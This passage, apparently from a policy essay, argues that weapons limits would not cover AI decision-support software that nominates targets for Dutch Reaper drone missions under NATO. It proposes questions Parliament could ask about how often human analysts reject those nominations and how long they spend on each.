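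None of these limits would cover a change in decision-support software, because the software is not part of the weapon. A NATO headquarters could let a software agent choose which houses its analysts examine, and every Dutch Reaper would still have the same missiles and the same crew deciding on each shot. When Parliament debates the mission, it could ask which software nominates targets, how many nominations people reject, and how long they spend on each.
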